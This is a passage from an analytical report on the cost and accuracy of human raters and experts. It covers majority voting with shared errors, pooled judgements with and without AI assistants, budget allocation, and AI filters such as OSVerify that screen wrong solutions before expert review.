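Experiments that vary expertise and time together are rarer. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review, describes one in which 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced physicians diagnosed written cases, either quickly or with encouragement to take their time. The emergency physicians were more accurate. According to the review, time pressure lowered accuracy in another study, of 42 physicians, but this experiment and one other didn't replicate that result. *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in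 time limited situations* had too few participants to test whether experience changes the effect of time pressure.

Evidence on how expertise and AI help combine is limited. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) studied people who track faces in videos. AI suggestions designed to miss as few faces as possible sped up both novices and veterans, while more restrained suggestions sped up only the veterans. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), experts who took a test with an AI assistant were more likely than others to notice and ignore its false statements. None of these experiments varies expertise, time and tools together.

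### Several weaker raters in place of a better one

Suppose five raters choose between two options, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the terms cover three, four and five correct raters. If each rater is 60% accurate, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is 45% accurate, the majority is right only 41% of the time, and adding more raters makes it worse.

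Adding raters improves accuracy slowly, even when each rater is more than 50% accurate. It takes seven independent raters who are each 60% accurate to match one who is 70% accurate, 17 to match one at 80%, and about 40 to match one at 90%.

Real raters also tend to make the same mistakes, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose raters are still 60% accurate overall, but 80% accurate on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. A majority of five is then right 94% of the time on the easier half and 32% on the harder half, or 63% overall. That is three points better than a single rater, compared with eight points if all questions were equally hard. The gain disappears with 17 raters, and with a very large number accuracy approaches 50%, because the majority is almost always right on the easier half and wrong on the harder half.

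When a group votes on a question with four options, an answer can win without a majority. Non-experts in GPQA answered correctly 34% of the time, so if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three options, the correct answer would be the most common and a large enough group would usually choose it. If most of them chose the same tempting wrong option, a larger group would be more likely to get the question wrong.

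Bowman and colleagues pooled answers from four people, weighted by confidence, and their results show how much real raters gain from pooling. For comparison, the last column below estimates how well an ordinary vote of four would do if errors were independent, wrong choices were spread evenly and ties were settled at random.

| | One person | Four people, pooled | Four people, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
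| MMLU, alone | 57.2% | 66.0% | 74% |
| QuALITY in five minutes, alone | 48.6% | 50.0% | 62% |
| MMLU, with AI assistant | 75.4% | 78.0% | 92% |
| QuALITY in five minutes, with AI assistant | 76.8% | 86.0% | 93% |

Without the assistant, pooling achieved about half of the possible gain on MMLU and about a tenth on QuALITY. A likely reason for the difference is that people know different subjects, so on an MMLU question about chemistry, one person who is sure of the answer can outweigh three who are guessing. On QuALITY, hurried readers of the same story probably search for the same words and miss the same passages, so each additional reader adds little.

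The pattern reversed when people used the assistant. On MMLU, everyone questioned the same model, and pooling their answers can't make up for a gap in the model's knowledge that people don't notice. On QuALITY, people could get different quotations from the assistant and check them against the story, so their remaining mistakes may have overlapped less.

These explanations are tentative because gains of one or three points on 100 questions could be noise, and the assisted and unassisted questions were different. However, Pang and colleagues' much larger data on hurried readers look similar. In their data, a single rater was right 48.2% of the time, and a majority of five raters was right on about half of the questions.

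### Dividing a fixed budget

Whether to buy many quick judgements or a few careful ones depends on price as well as accuracy. In Parrish and colleagues' study, a judgement from a rater who had 90 seconds with the story cost about $0.42, including the bonus, and was right 68% of the time. Bowman and colleagues' participants earned at least $20 an hour. At $20 an hour, a person who reads a story and answers 20 questions in an hour would cost $1 per question.

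One careful reader is much better value here than five quick ones. Pang and colleagues' untimed raters were individually right about 91% of the time on questions with four options. Five quick raters would cost $2.11 and together reach 81% on two-option questions, but only if their errors were independent.

The comparison changes if the company has only one question about each story. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Bowman and colleagues, so one careful answer would cost at least $5. The same $5 would buy 11 quick judgements, and the majority would be right about 90% of the time if the raters' errors were independent. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on how many errors the quick raters share, and the QuALITY results suggest that they share many.

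For questions that need training, the equation for majorities roughly estimates how accurate an expert must be to justify the higher cost. If one expert costs as much as five non-experts who are each 60% accurate, the expert is better value when more than 68% accurate. That threshold falls to 63% if the non-experts share errors as in the earlier example. If non-experts are less than 50% accurate on a two-option question, no number of them can replace the expert.

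A company can vary the number of raters per question, and *BUOCA* (2019) describes a method for doing this within a budget, with fewer crowdworkers on easy items. On a two-option question, replacing one rater with a majority vote of five independent raters adds 5 percentage points of accuracy if each is 95% accurate, 14 points at 80%, 8 points at 60% and nothing at 50%. Extra votes are therefore most useful on questions of medium difficulty.

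For the same reason, *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) recommends setting aside a few highly ambiguous items when money is short. That maximises overall accuracy, but a company that wants to catch a model's subtle mistakes may care most about those items.

*Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) instead sends the hard items to experts and leaves the rest to a model. With the same budget, this improved annotation quality on three tasks by an average of 0.50, 4.86 and 4.54 percentage points over the best earlier method of dividing work between experts and a model. The two recommendations are compatible, because more votes from the same crowd don't help on a question that splits the crowd evenly, but an expert may find that question easy.

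### Filtering wrong solutions before experts review them

When most answers are wrong, experts can spend nearly all their time rejecting them. In October 2026, Nie and colleagues tested AI filters for this situation. A filter can reject a solution before an expert sees it, and should remove as many wrong solutions as possible while losing very few correct ones.

Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct, R the share of wrong solutions that the filter rejects, and *f* the share of correct ones that it rejects by mistake. For each correct solution that survives, experts have to review

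1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − f))

solutions in total. The 1 is the correct solution itself, and the rest is the number of wrong ones that get through with it.

Nie and colleagues compared repeated voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times, with their system OSVerify, which proposes specific errors and then checks each one. They also trained a version of OSVerify to do the checking step better. The table shows the share of wrong solutions each method rejected with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at three limits on *f*.

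| Problems and method | f = 0% | f up to 5% | f up to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putnam competition, repeated voting | 0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Putnam competition, OSVerify | 0% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
| Putnam competition, trained OSVerify | 85.8% | 89.6% | 92.3% |
| Research-level, repeated voting | 29.5% | 35.9% | 48.8% |
| Research-level, OSVerify | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| Research-level, trained OSVerify | 57.8% | 62.3% | 62.7% |

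If one solution in ten is correct, experts review ten solutions for each correct one without a filter. With the research-level rates at the 5% limit, they review about seven when repeated voting filters the solutions first, about five with OSVerify, and slightly fewer with the trained version of OSVerify.

Adding votes from the same model soon stops helping, much as adding raters stops helping when they share errors. Nie and colleagues tried up to 64 votes, and the share of wrong solutions rejected levelled off. More votes give a better estimate of how likely the model is to reject a solution, but a model that usually misses a particular error will usually miss it on the next vote too.

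The published rates are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each cut-off using the correct solutions in the test set. A company would have to choose it using other solutions and might lose more than 5% of the correct ones. The results at 0% are also unstable, with a standard deviation of 15 points across resampling trials for OSVerify on the research-level problems. However, the rates may understate what stronger models could achieve, because the researchers used relatively weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the model doing the checking.

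Running the filter first saves expert time, but it doesn't necessarily make the final result more accurate than running it last. Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026) show this with a simple model in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation*. If successive checks catch shares d1 and d2 of the errors that reach them, the share that survives both is (1 − d1)(1 − d2) in either order. Kothari and colleagues all work for the data company Centific and haven't tested the model in an experiment.

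In the model, an expert catches the same share of errors with or without a filter. This assumption is doubtful, because the errors a filter misses are probably subtler than average. Suppose an expert approves 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and one solution in ten is correct. Without a filter, half of the approved solutions are correct. A filter with OSVerify's research-level rates at the 5% limit would raise that share to 69%. But if the remaining errors are subtle enough to double the expert's false approval rate to 20%, the share would be only 53%. The expert would still review far fewer solutions, but the approved ones would be only slightly more likely to be correct than without the filter.
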